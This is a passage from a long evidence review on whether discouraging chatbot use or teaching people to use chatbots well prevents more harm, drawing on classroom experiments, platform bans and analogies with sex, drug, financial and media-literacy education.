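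The students learned from it, and several felt guilty. One was shocked to find that their ChatGPT use consumed more water than they usually drank. Yet in the week of the trial, only four used ChatGPT less. Four used it more, and the group's total messages rose by 18.6%. Of the students who used it more, one was applying for jobs and another had writing to do, so the increase isn't a sign of defiance. With nine people and no comparison group, a single deadline can change the total. The students' comments are more informative. Most said that ChatGPT was too useful to give up, and some thought their own use was too small to matter.

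They had a point that their own use was small. Graves and colleagues assumed that each message takes 2.9 watt-hours of energy and 16.9 millilitres of water. At six messages a day, the average in their pilot study, a year's use comes to about 37 litres of water and 6.4 kilowatt-hours, roughly the electricity an oven uses in three hours. An agent that works for hours on a programming task uses far more than a chat message, so the environmental argument is stronger for heavy users. For most people, an appeal about artists or workers may be harder to dismiss, but researchers have hardly tested such appeals.

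### Bans that somebody enforces

By April 2023, 18 sites in the Stack Exchange question-and-answer network had banned AI-written answers. Volunteer moderators found these answers using their own judgment and detection software, deleted them, and suspended some of the people who posted them. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared these sites with similar ones that had no ban.

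Before the bans, both groups of sites had about the same share of answers that seemed to be written by AI. Afterwards the share fell sharply on the sites with bans and rose slightly on the others. AI-written answers didn't disappear, and the detection software may have missed some that people had edited. The bans also covered only what people posted, so someone could still ask ChatGPT a question privately and never visit the site.

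Banning AI raised the number of questions on the sites by 13%, perhaps because people expected to hear from humans, but lowered the share that got an accepted answer within eight hours by 3.3 percentage points. Both changes appeared only on sites about subjects such as culture, the arts and everyday life. There, questions rose by about a quarter, and the share with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 6.7 points from nearly 20%. Ma's team found no clear change in either measure on science and technology sites.

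Some of the answers may have been slower because people took more care, since they wrote longer and more personal questions and answers after the bans. The sites that banned AI may also have had members who already disliked it, although Ma and colleagues matched them with sites of similar age, size and activity. A ban is easier to enforce in a community that voted for it than in a class that had it imposed.

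Schools find enforcement harder. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory programming course that banned AI in earlier semesters and later allowed it. Records of students' typing show that they pasted more code once AI was allowed. The paper infers that a good part of the code pasted under the ban was already AI-written. If so, the ban reduced AI use but did not come close to stopping it. The ban's effect is uncertain, though, because AI tools improved and became more popular over the same period, so students would probably have used them more anyway.

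It takes a lot of supervision to keep students from using chatbots. In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers at Middlebury told some students not to use AI while they studied. Two proctors watched each computer room and noted any violations on a seating chart, and the researchers later asked the students which tools they had used. A teacher can supervise an exam this way, but not an essay that students write at home.

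Even a national government had trouble keeping people away from ChatGPT. A dispute over data privacy left Italians without legal access to it from 31 March to 28 April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Google searches for VPNs, services that can make a user seem to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban and returned to normal over the next three. Programmers' productivity also recovered quickly, which is consistent with people finding a way around the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) found a similar rise in searches but cautions that the searches came from all Italian internet users, so they don't show how many programmers evaded the ban.

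Scientists seem to have behaved in much the same way. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that they used ChatGPT more in countries where it was prohibited. Scientists in many of those countries write in English as a foreign language, so they may have had more to gain from its help. The finding therefore doesn't show that prohibition made ChatGPT more attractive.

### Who stops, and for how long

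A ban can greatly reduce chatbot use without reducing the most harmful uses. Suppose seven students in a class ask a chatbot to explain difficult ideas and three have it write their essays. If the seven obey a ban and the three ignore it, the number of users falls by 70%, but the chatbot writes as many essays as before. Something like this could happen at Middlebury, where 80.3% of AI users had used it to explain concepts and 23.5% to write essays. Contractor and Reyes didn't ask which of these uses students would give up first.

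Some groups said they would comply more than others. Men were considerably more likely than women to say they would still use AI under a ban. Black students said they would reduce their use more sharply than white students did, while art and literature students would change little, partly because they used AI less to begin with. In the experiment with 720 crowd workers, those who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use a language model for the task, so the frequent users a campaign most wants to reach may be the hardest to persuade.

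Some Middlebury students complained that blanket bans make those who obey fall behind those who secretly break them. Contractor and Reyes compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by breaking an agreement that everyone would be better off keeping. Such a student may already want to stop and only need assurance that others will too, which enforcement can provide but a moral appeal can't. But not every student is in that position, since only 37.6% of those surveyed thought AI improved their grades.

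It is unclear how long these effects last. The crowd workers and survey-takers did a single task, the students in the environmental study used the extension for a week, and Ma's team followed Stack Exchange for about four months. A request that works during a five-minute survey may not work throughout a degree. Social norms might last longer because people keep reminding one another of them, but these studies didn't test norms separately from rules or requests.

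Bender's more modest goal requires only that people who want to refuse chatbots can do so without much disadvantage, even if most people keep using them. Some students in Hossain's study already refused AI on ethical grounds. *'AI' Harm Reduction* (2026), the slides for a teaching discussion at the University of California San Diego, asks staff to assume that they can neither detect nor ban AI, and to consider how to support students who object to it. A teacher can make refusal easier for these students by offering them another assignment, without having to change anyone else's mind.

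## Does the harm come from using chatbots or from how they are used?

If every use of a chatbot does some harm, people can avoid the harm only by using chatbots less. If the harm comes from particular uses, such as having a chatbot write an essay, guidance may prevent it while preserving the benefits. Researchers have tested this most directly for harm to learning, because they can let some students use AI but not others, then test everyone without it. The results depend heavily on what students do with the AI and how long they study.

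### The same half hour, with and without AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a spring 2025 experiment with 211 Middlebury undergraduates, run by Contractor and Reyes, who also surveyed students there about bans. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half were allowed to use ChatGPT or any other AI, and the rest had to work without it. Everyone then took a short test unaided. About a week later, they returned for a second, unannounced test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

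| | AI forbidden | AI allowed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% | 63.5% | 0.28 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 53.9% | 0.21 |
| First essay (0–10) | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.34 |
| Second essay, written unaided (0–10) | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.24 |

The figures for the students with AI are the other group's average plus the estimated effect. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and a gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of a class past about 8% of her classmates.

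The later results are less certain than the immediate ones (p = 0.068 for the test and 0.083 for the essay). Cheating may also explain part of the immediate gain, which falls to 0.15 standard deviations without the students who admitted using unauthorised help on the first test. Still, the ban didn't protect these students' learning and probably reduced it slightly.

Both groups studied for about 33 minutes, and there was little else to do in the computer room. The experiment therefore measures how much students learn in a fixed time. Outside the laboratory, a student who can finish the essay in ten minutes with a chatbot may spend the other 23 on something else.

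### When AI saves time

In a Brazilian trial that let students decide how long to study, those who could use ChatGPT scored lower on a later test. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports that 120 business students had two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute presentation. Half could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest were told to avoid all AI assistants. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5% (p = 0.002).

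The ChatGPT group studied for 3.2 hours on average and the others for 5.8. Adjusting for study time shrinks the gap from 11 points to 6.5. Barcaui concludes that AI also made the studying shallower, but given the standard errors he reports for the adjusted averages, the remaining gap could be anywhere from about 0 to 13 points.

The trial has other weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the group without ChatGPT avoided AI. Each student researched one topic, but the test covered all the topics equally, so many questions were about material a student had at most heard in classmates' presentations. The students also weren't tested straight after the presentations, so it's unclear whether the ChatGPT group forgot more or learned less to begin with.

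The American and Brazilian results are compatible, because

knowledge gained = hours of study × knowledge gained per hour

The Middlebury students without AI scored about 31% before they studied and 50% a week afterwards, a gain of 19 points. Access to AI added 3.9 points, which made the gain about a fifth larger. If learning is proportional to study time, a student with AI could study 17% less and learn as much, since 1.2 × 0.83 is about 1. Barcaui's ChatGPT group studied 45% less. If AI also raised their learning per hour by a fifth, they would have learned 1.2 × 0.55 = 0.66 times as much as the students without ChatGPT, or about a third less. This calculation is rough and combines two quite different tasks, but it shows how the same chatbot can raise what students learn per hour and lower what they learn in total.

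Contractor and Reyes describe a study by Strömberg and colleagues of Chinese secondary students that fits this explanation. AI users who rushed through their homework accounted for most of the loss in exam scores, while those who spent as long on it as students without AI scored just as well. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) likewise found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them.

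### Hints instead of answers

An early experiment with GPT-4 showed that the harm can depend on a chatbot's design. Bastani and colleagues had 839 Turkish high-school pupils practise mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version, or without AI. The tutor version gave teacher-written hints and withheld the answers. Pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower than them on a later exam taken without AI. Pupils with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

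The safeguards largely prevented the harm but added no lasting benefit, so abstaining worked just as well. They also changed the product rather than teaching the pupils, who needed no effort to use the chatbot properly because the safeguards kept it from doing the work for them.

Three later experiments also compared no AI, free use and some form of steered use. The table gives their results and Bastani's in standard deviations, relative to students without AI, as Contractor and Reyes report or calculate them. Students took all the final tests without AI.

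| Experiment | Free use | Steered use | How researchers steered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani: 839 pupils, mathematics | −0.19 | −0.01 | Software gave hints and withheld answers |
| Hou: 95 undergraduates, construction engineering | +0.09 | +0.86 | A structured series of prompts |
| Bassner: 275 students, programming | −0.01 | −0.07 | A purpose-built AI tutor |
| Franco: 572 students, Esperanto | +0.04 | −0.12 | Brief written advice |

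Letting students use chatbots freely did noticeable harm only in Turkey, and steering their use helped in only two of the four experiments. By far the largest benefit came from the smallest experiment, which had about 30 students in each group. Franco's result is the most relevant to teaching, because students were free to ignore the advice. The advice led them to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT, but their exam scores didn't improve.

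Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 experiments in which some students had AI and others didn't. On average, access to AI raised unaided scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). This average may overstate the benefit of using AI at home, because several of the experiments used specially designed tutors or supervised sessions, and the 14 don't include Barcaui's trial. Even so, it counts against the view that AI prevents learning however students use it.

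In the Middlebury chat logs, 46 of the students who used ChatGPT worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 7 had it do the work for them, and 20 did both. Graders rated the first essays of the seven 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. Their unaided essays a week later were slightly worse than the other students' (−0.14), and so were their test scores (−0.24). Students who had only worked with ChatGPT scored 0.24 higher on the later test.

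Only seven students had ChatGPT do the work, which is too few to establish anything. They also chose how to use it, so they may have cared less about the topic from the start. The count is uncertain too, because an AI model that sorted the same conversations put 18 students in that group. The 20 students who both had ChatGPT do work for them and worked with it scored at least as well on the tests as those who only worked with it, so having ChatGPT write some of the text doesn't seem to prevent learning if the student also uses it to understand the subject.

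In answers to an open question about AI and learning, 69% of the students wrote that the effect depends on how a student uses it. A lesson that made only this point would have taught most of them little. Contractor and Reyes argue that students have AI do their work when they care more about the essay's grade, or their free time, than about learning. Before chatbots, even students who cared only about the grade had to read and write to earn it. If Contractor and Reyes are right, changing what students must do to earn the grade may help more than explaining the technology.

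### Three emails before an exam

The best evidence for guidance comes from a Chilean university. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, the economist Sebastian Gallegos (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT he built for an econometrics course, using lecture notes, exercises and exams from ten previous semesters. All the students could use it. Before the midterm, he sent a randomly chosen third of them three emails encouraging them to try it. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, from 51%, but midterm grades hardly changed.

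Before the final exam, about half the students, chosen by a new random draw, received three emails on how to study with the chatbot, each with a prompt to copy and paste. One prompt had the chatbot act as a tutor and let the student complete each step, with the instruction "Do not give me the final answer". Another had it write exam-style questions without solutions and then correct the student's answers. The last had it solve an exercise and then point out which part of its own answer might be wrong.

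This guidance raised final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations. About 77% of the students who received it passed, compared with 65% of the others. Business students, whose exam had two parts, gained on the questions that required written reasoning, but their multiple-choice scores barely changed.

None of the emails explained tokens, training or next-word prediction. A student who believed that the chatbot looked up its answers in a database could still have followed them. The experiment supports practical teaching, but only to a limited extent, because it shows that ready-made prompts can help and does not show that students learned to write their own.

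The evidence that guidance works and encouragement doesn't is also weaker than the two results suggest. The 95% intervals overlap, at −0.17 to 0.28 standard deviations for encouragement and 0.02 to 0.41 for guidance, so the true effects could be the same. The guidance emails also raised use of the course chatbot by 11 points, about as much as the encouragement had. The prompts in those emails listed topics to practise, including two kinds of statistical model, and the course's coordinators signed the emails, so some students may have taken the topics as hints about the exam. Emails with the same topics but no mention of AI would have shown how much the chatbot contributed.

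In *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, a post for J-PAL, a network that promotes randomised trials, Gallegos says schools that focus on restricting AI may miss an opportunity. His experiment can't show whether restriction would have worked better or worse, because the university didn't let him deny anyone the course chatbot, and 95% of the students without guidance used some AI to study.

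### Undisclosed work and unchecked citations

Whether the harm comes from using chatbots or from how they are used depends on the kind of misuse. With unchecked citations, guidance can in principle prevent the harm as well as abstaining would, because a user who looks up each citation avoids the harm while still benefiting from the chatbot.

A student who hands in a chatbot's essay as her own deceives her teacher and gets no practice at writing. Saying that a chatbot wrote it would remove the deception, but she still wouldn't have practiced. To avoid both harms, she has to write the essay herself, perhaps after asking the chatbot to explain the subject.

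If a teacher bans AI, even careful use breaks the rule, so some harmless uses count as misuse, such as asking a chatbot to explain a difficult paragraph. A narrower rule against submitting AI-written text would prohibit the harmful use and still allow such explanations, though it would be no easier to enforce.

*Giving University Exams in the Age of Chatbots* (Ploum, 2026) describes an exam at the École Polytechnique de Louvain in Belgium, for a course on open-source software, that let students choose whether to use a chatbot but regulated how they used it. Those who wanted one had to say so in advance, share their prompts and take responsibility for any mistakes (Willison, 2026). Only 3 of 60 students chose to use one. These students may have been unusually sceptical of chatbots, and they were not randomly assigned to stricter or looser conditions. But the exam suggests that people may choose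 not to use a chatbot when they have to answer for what it writes.

### AI literacy and cheating

Understanding AI could lead students to use it more honestly, but it could also help them cheat more skilfully. The research doesn't yet show which effect is stronger.

Measurement is again part of the difficulty. Some AI literacy scales include questions about following ethical principles, so a student who describes herself as honest gets a higher literacy score. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and the Responsible Use of Generative AI*, which concerns university students in Peru, distinguishes knowledge and disposition from conduct. It avoids some of this problem by asking separately what students did with a particular tool in a particular graded assignment.

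*The perceived impact of artificial intelligence on academic learning* is less encouraging about technical knowledge. It surveyed students on technical courses, who said that when they used AI for assignments, they most often made small changes so that the text would pass for human writing. They rarely disclosed that they had used AI. The paper notes that this partly conflicts with earlier research suggesting that AI literacy reduces unethical conduct. But students on technical courses don't necessarily score higher on AI literacy, and the comparison can't show that knowledge made anyone less honest.

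The review *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* cites a study in which students who received AI literacy training scored lower on AI dependence than those who didn't. A student can rely heavily on AI and disclose it every time, so dependence isn't the same as cheating. The review also recommends some exercises that restrict AI use, such as writing a first draft without it. If a course that included them reduced cheating, it would be hard to credit the teaching alone.

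Other research suggests that opportunity and justification matter more than how often a student uses AI. *Generative AI-related academic misconduct among medical students* (Yang, 2026) surveyed 359 students at a Chinese university. In the previous academic year, 17.8% had submitted AI-generated work without the required disclosure or used AI to reword text to avoid detection. Students who saw more opportunity to misuse AI, or found it easier to justify, were more willing to do it. Once Yang accounted for these attitudes, how often a student used AI for studying made no clear difference.

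Yang didn't measure AI literacy, and having an excuse for cheating may be much the same as being willing to cheat. But the Middlebury experiment provides randomised evidence that the opportunity to cheat matters. Both groups had to take the first test without help. About 4% of the students without AI broke this rule, compared with about 17% of those who had just spent half an hour with a ChatGPT account open in their browser. The same rule applied to everyone, so confusion about it is unlikely to explain the difference.

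The evidence is mixed on whether clearer rules reduce misuse. *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (2026), a review of 16 publications, concludes that guidance for each assignment, disclosure rules and ethics teaching seem to reduce the risk of cheating more than detection alone. In Yang's survey, however, uncertainty about the rules didn't help predict who was willing to misuse AI after accounting for opportunity, excuses and similar factors.

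Chatbots may also have changed how students cheat more than how many do. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites research in which middle- and high-school students reported about as much cheating as before ChatGPT. These self-reports may leave out AI use that teachers would count as cheating, since the review of 16 publications found that students don't consider all AI help to be cheating.

### Teaching and discouragement have not met in a trial

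None of these experiments compared the harm among people assigned to lessons about AI with the harm among people assigned to a plea or rule against using it. Hou's and Franco's come closest, since each had a group with guidance and a group without AI. But the researchers kept AI away from the second group, whereas a school that merely discourages AI would have to include the students who use it anyway when measuring harm.

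A simple model shows what a direct trial would need to measure. Let u be the average harm to someone who uses a chatbot in the ordinary way, s the harm if she stops, and g the harm if she follows good guidance. If discouragement gets a share c of users to stop, and teaching gets a share t to change how they use it, then

harm prevented by discouragement = c(u − s)

harm prevented by teaching = t(u − g)

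In the Turkish experiment, stopping would have spared a pupil a loss of 0.19 standard deviations, and switching to the tutor version would have spared them 0.18, so the approach that changed more pupils' behavior would have helped more. In Hou's experiment, stopping would have left students 0.09 worse off, while guidance left them 0.77 better off. In Franco's experiment, neither stopping nor guidance would have helped.

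There is little evidence on whether c or t is larger. The direct request to crowd workers stopped about a quarter of those who would otherwise have used AI. In Chile, 62% of students without the guidance reported using AI mostly as a tutor, and the emails raised this by 10 percentage points, which is also about a quarter of those who would otherwise not have done so. The two figures may be similar by coincidence, since the first comes from a detection program applied to a paid task and the second from students' own reports before an important exam.

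A trial would also have to keep students in one group from seeing what another group was taught. In Chile, 35% of the students whom Gallegos had not selected for guidance said they had seen it anyway, about half of them through classmates. Researchers could assign whole schools instead of individual students, as long as they had enough schools. They would need to follow students for months and record their unaided work, their cheating and how much they used AI, because a programme that improved one of these could easily worsen another.

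## Does the comparison with abstinence-only sex education hold?

People who would rather teach than discourage often compare a campaign against chatbots with telling teenagers not to have sex. In Undark, Moore and Ogbunu argue that those who want everyone to refuse AI are repeating the mistake of abstinence-only sex education, which tells the young to wait until marriage. Their argument has four steps:

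1. Abstinence-only teaching didn't reduce teenage pregnancies or infections, and may have increased them.
2. People will use chatbots whatever anyone tells them, because chatbots are widely available and make life easier or more entertaining.
3. People who do something risky come to less harm if they understand it.
4. Teaching therefore prevents more harm than urging people to abstain.

Moore and Ogbunu also draw a comparison with ZeroCovid, the attempt to eliminate the coronavirus through strict lockdowns, which they blame for a backlash in China and for deepening political divisions in America. Governments enforced that policy, so it is better evidence about bans than about a teacher's plea not to use language models. They also anticipate the complaint that they are offering vague "harm reduction" when the problem needs something more drastic.

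Others embrace the term "harm reduction", which means accepting that people will do a risky thing and trying to make it safer, as some public health programmes do for opioids. Aniefuna (2025), in *Prohibition Didn’t Stop Alcohol Use. Will It Work With AI?*, recommends it for schools after focus groups with 17 teachers, most of whom preferred guidance to bans. When the researchers asked some of the teachers to plan lessons with AI, they discovered that several schools had blocked chatbots on their devices, and soon found ways round the blocks. Pupils presumably find them too. But the focus groups recorded what teachers wanted, and Aniefuna leaves future research to test whether harm reduction works.

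### How well each kind of sex education worked

The Community Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of American public health experts, published a large summary of the older research, *Preventing HIV/AIDS, Other STIs, and Teen Pregnancy* (2009). It pooled 21 studies of programmes that promote abstinence and mention contraception, if at all, only to point out how often it fails. In a companion review, the Task Force pooled 62 studies of comprehensive programmes, which teach ways to make sex safer and often recommend abstinence as well. The table gives odds ratios with 95% intervals. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common among teenagers in the programme than among those outside it.

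| Outcome | Abstinence programmes | Comprehensive programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Any sexual activity | 0.81 (0.70–0.94) | 0.84 (0.75–0.95) |
| Unprotected sex | 1.07 (0.86–1.33) | 0.70 (0.60–0.82) |
| Sexually transmitted infections | 1.08 (0.90–1.29) | 0.65 (0.47–0.90) |
| Pregnancy | 1.15 (1.00–1.32) | 0.88 (0.60–1.30) |

Abstinence programmes appear to have reduced sexual activity about as much as comprehensive ones did, but that result depends on studies without random assignment. In the randomised trials, the ratio for sexual activity was 0.94, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.10, so abstinence programmes may have had no effect. Comprehensive programmes reduced unprotected sex and infections, though most of the evidence on infections came from high-risk teenagers recruited in clinics.

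The Task Force concluded that the evidence on abstinence programmes was insufficient to tell whether they worked. Santelli, Kantor and colleagues (2017) are more definite in *Abstinence-Only-Until-Marriage*, citing a review of 13 programmes and a national evaluation of four more. Neither found any effect on when teenagers started having sex or how many partners they had. Santelli and colleagues also oppose such programmes on human rights grounds, but their summary of the trials doesn't depend on that.

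The claim that abstinence teaching backfired has much less support. The Task Force warned that its estimate for pregnancy was unreliable. *Abstinence-Only Education and Teen Pregnancy Rates* (Stanger-Hall and Hall, 2011) found more teenage pregnancies in American states whose policies emphasized abstinence more, even after accounting for income, education and ethnicity. But a state with many teenage pregnancies may adopt abstinence teaching in response, and a comparison of 48 states can't rule that out.

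Later research is also less favourable to comprehensive programmes. *Meta-Analysis of Federally Funded Adolescent Pregnancy Prevention Program Evaluations* (Juras, Kelsey and colleagues, 2022) pooled 52 studies of programmes funded by the American government, most of them comprehensive. It found no statistically significant benefit on any of seven outcomes, and classroom programmes did worst. *Sex Education in the Spotlight*, a review of reviews, reports that half of the reviews of school programmes judged the programmes ineffective at promoting healthy behaviour or reducing risk.

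Trials that follow a few hundred teenagers for a year or two can miss a small effect on births. Mark and Wu (2022), in *More comprehensive sex education reduced teen births*, used birth certificates instead. They compared 55 American counties that received federal funding for comprehensive programmes with other counties in the same state and year. The funding reduced teenage births by 3.3% (confidence interval 0.3% to 6.3%). Since many teenagers in those counties never attended a programme, the effect on those who did was probably larger.

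Comprehensive sex education therefore has better evidence behind it than abstinence-only teaching, but its advantage is modest. The comparison gives reason to expect only modest results from lessons about chatbots.

### Condoms and biology

The comprehensive programmes taught teenagers what to do, such as how to use a condom or refuse sex without one, rather than relying on explanations of how reproduction happens. One widely used programme that Mark and Wu describe combined weekly sessions on relationships, assertiveness and decisions with community service. Some programmes also handed out condoms or tested for infections.

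Teaching people how chatbots work, including tokens and preference training, is like teaching reproductive biology, while teaching practical knowledge, such as looking up a reference before citing it, is like teaching condom use. Moore and Ogbunu want people to "look under the hood", but their analogy supports the practical lesson more. The emails that raised exam scores in Chile also taught practical knowledge.

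Access to contraception may matter more than either kind of sex education. Mark and Wu note that the effect they found was about half that of a Colorado programme that made contraception easier to get. The nearest equivalents for chatbots are changes to the product, such as working links to sources or a tutor that withholds the answer, like the one Bastani tested in Turkey.

The analogy also allows teaching and discouraging to be combined. Many comprehensive programmes describe abstinence as the best option and then teach protection for those who don't choose it. *Systematic Review of Abstinence-Plus HIV Prevention Programs in High-Income Countries* (Underhill, Operario and Montgomery, 2007) describes a worry that each message might undermine the other. The Task Force found no sign that comprehensive programmes increased sexual activity, and its pooled results point to a decrease. A teacher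 could likewise ask students to write their first drafts without a chatbot and still show them how to check a chatbot's output.

Abstinence-only teaching was distinctive because it withheld information. Santelli and colleagues cite a 2004 congressional report that found false or misleading claims about reproductive health in 11 of 13 widely used programmes. The comparison would hold for a campaign that told people only about chatbots' failures and concealed how much they have improved, but most of the refusers discussed earlier, such as Bender and McIntyre, do not do this.

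This weakens the warning that people who refuse to use chatbots will be easy to manipulate. In the Searchlight poll, people who didn't use chatbots were about as likely as regular users to know what "hallucination" means. People can also learn, without opening a chatbot, that it may have been told to persuade them. Non-users need that knowledge because they will still read posts and advertisements that other people made with AI.

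### How chatbots differ from sex

Abstinence until marriage means giving up something nearly everyone wants, and for a long time. Santelli and colleagues report that American women first have sex at a median age of 17.8 and first marry at 26.5, a gap of almost nine years, and that the gap for men is nearly twelve years. In the Pew survey described earlier, about half of American adults didn't use chatbots at all. Some of them will start, but people evidently find it much easier to go without chatbots than without sex.

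A request to avoid chatbots can also be much narrower than a request to abstain from sex. A teacher who wants no AI used on an essay is asking students to abstain for only a few hours and, unlike a sex educator, can supervise them by having them write it in class.

In another way, AI is harder to avoid than sex. In *Why avoiding AI is not a viable solution*, Heilweil argues that most people won't be able to opt out, because employers and companies will decide for them. Google's search engine already answers questions with AI, and businesses buy language models that their customers never see. A person can decline to open ChatGPT but may have little say over what her bank uses to answer her letters. Lessons on writing prompts wouldn't help her with that either. A right to reach a human would help her more, but neither teaching nor personal refusal provides one.

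The comparison also depends on whether precautions can make the activity safer. A condom removes most of the risk of infection and leaves most of what people want from sex. Checking a chatbot's answers offers similar protection against errors, but no precaution gives a student the practice she misses when a chatbot writes her essay.

The two cases also differ in harm to others. Protection reduces the harm that sex can do to a partner, but writing better prompts doesn't restore an illustrator's lost commission. For harms like this, the right comparison is with an activity that people ought to do less, such as driving in a crowded city, where teaching drivers how engines work would do little to reduce traffic.

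Finally, chatbots are new and norms about when to use them are still forming, whereas abstinence campaigns have always addressed teenagers who already knew about sex. Heilweil describes high-school Luddite clubs and dating profiles on which avoiding AI counts in someone's favour. These are anecdotes, and Heilweil doubts that personal refusal can bring structural change. Still, Moore and Ogbunu's claim that people will use chatbots anyway is a prediction about habits that could change, and they support it mainly by pointing out how widespread and useful the technology is.

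### Lessons that people learned and did not follow

Schools and employers have also spent decades teaching people about drugs, money and fraud, and these precedents show how often knowledge changes behavior.

The least encouraging case is D.A.R.E., in which American police officers teach schoolchildren about drugs. The core course has 17 weekly lessons of 45 to 60 minutes, far more than any chatbot lesson researchers have tested. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) pooled 20 studies and found that D.A.R.E. improved attitudes and social skills by 0.10 standard deviations and reduced drug use by 0.05. An effect of 0.05 would move an average pupil past about 2% of her classmates. The gains in attitudes were smaller in studies with longer follow-ups, and a ten-year follow-up found slightly worse results among pupils who had taken the course.

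But D.A.R.E. tells children not to take drugs, so its failure is one of discouragement as well as teaching. Lessons that only supply facts are a cleaner test of teaching alone. *Standalone knowledge-based school interventions to improve knowledge and reduce use*, a summary by the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), cites one study of 165 pupils in which such lessons raised knowledge by 0.91 standard deviations, a large gain. The research it summarises found no matching fall in drug use. The agency rates the effectiveness of these lessons as unknown because few good studies exist.

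Some school programmes do better. In *Universal school-based prevention for illicit drug use*, Faggiano (2014) reports that programmes teaching social skills, such as how to turn down an offer, had small protective effects on some outcomes. Faggiano recommends using these programmes only as part of a wider strategy.

Such effects fade at different rates. *Individual-, family- and school-based interventions to prevent multiple risk behaviours* pooled trials that followed pupils for more than a year after programmes for whole classes or schools. It found no average benefit for alcohol (odds ratio 1.01) or tobacco (1.00), and a possible but uncertain benefit for cannabis (0.68, interval 0.42 to 1.09). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of School-Based Preventive Interventions Targeting E-Cigarette Use* found that lessons on e-cigarettes reduced use straight afterwards, but the effect was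 no longer significant at the longest follow-ups, 6 to 36 months later. It became significant again when the reviewers left out trials shorter than a year, so the effect didn't simply fade with time. One of the six programmes increased e-cigarette use.

Financial education has a better record. *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2022) pooled 76 randomized experiments with more than 160,000 people and found that such education improves both knowledge and behavior. Preliminary figures from 68 trials (Kaiser, 2019) put the gain at 0.205 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.085 for behavior, about two fifths as much.

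These results partly overturned a more pessimistic 2014 review by Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer. According to Kaiser and colleagues, that review found that financial education explained only 0.1% of the differences in people's behavior. Kaiser and colleagues estimate from the newer experiments that the average effect is at least three times as large as the one earlier work found, and they consider it large enough to matter economically.

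In a wider set of 126 studies, Kaiser and Menkhoff's *Does Financial Education Impact Financial Literacy and Financial Behavior* found weaker-than-average effects on people with low incomes and on how people handle debt. Compulsory courses also tended to work less well, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to put a course on chatbots into every school.

### Practice in real conditions

Chatbot lessons might last longer than drug lessons because students can use them sooner. A child may hear about cocaine years before anyone offers her any, but she can use a chatbot lesson the same evening. Training against phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords, offers a way to test this idea because people receive it right when they make a mistake.

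Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent fake phishing emails to 14,773 employees of a large company over 15 months. Some employees who fell for one went straight to a voluntary training page that explained which clues they had missed and offered tips, a video and quizzes. Employees who got this training became more likely to fall for later emails. Lain and colleagues suspect that it may have given them a false sense that the company's security would protect them.

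Warnings worked much better. Fewer people fell for a doubtful email when a short notice above it warned that it looked suspicious. Adding the reasons, for example that a link led somewhere other than where it seemed to, made no significant difference.

The notice in Lain's experiment made people warier only of the emails that carried it. ChatGPT's standard line about mistakes accompanies every answer, so it can't show users which answers to doubt. To warn selectively, a chatbot would first have to identify which of its sentences are doubtful, whereas the company in the experiment knew which emails were fake because it had written them.

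Media literacy is most similar to chatbot literacy, because both involve judging whether a claim is true. Its results also look the best. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* pooled 49 experiments with 81,155 people. Lessons reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 standard deviations, improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.76 and reduced their sharing of misinformation by 1.04.

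The figure for telling true news from false may partly measure suspicion. Altay and Pfänder, in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation*, object that researchers usually take the difference between people's ratings of true and false news, which can change when people merely become more distrustful. Suppose a reader believes 90% of true stories and 60% of false ones, a difference of 30 points. After a lesson, she believes 70% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, a difference of 40 points. On the standard statistical model of such judgments, she has become more reluctant to believe any story but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

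Whether that helps her depends, as with chatbots, on how much of what she reads is false. Her error rate falls from 35% to 30% if half of it is false, but doubles from 15% to 30% if only a tenth is. A chatbot lesson that used the methods and measures of media literacy could appear very successful while having the same effect that the Estonian text seems to have had.

Researchers also know little about how long the effects of media lessons last. The Social Science Research Council calls for more evidence and mentions one study in which people still knew the material a year later. It also reports that courses worked better when they had more sessions and worse when they fit several lessons into a few sessions.

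### Where discouragement has worked

Smoking is the obvious example of successful discouragement. More than four in ten American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, and only about one in ten does today, though school lessons probably contributed little to the decline. *The promise of long-term effectiveness of school-based smoking prevention programs* cites an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations, with larger effects for interactive programmes, but it also cites reviews that concluded most such programmes don't work.

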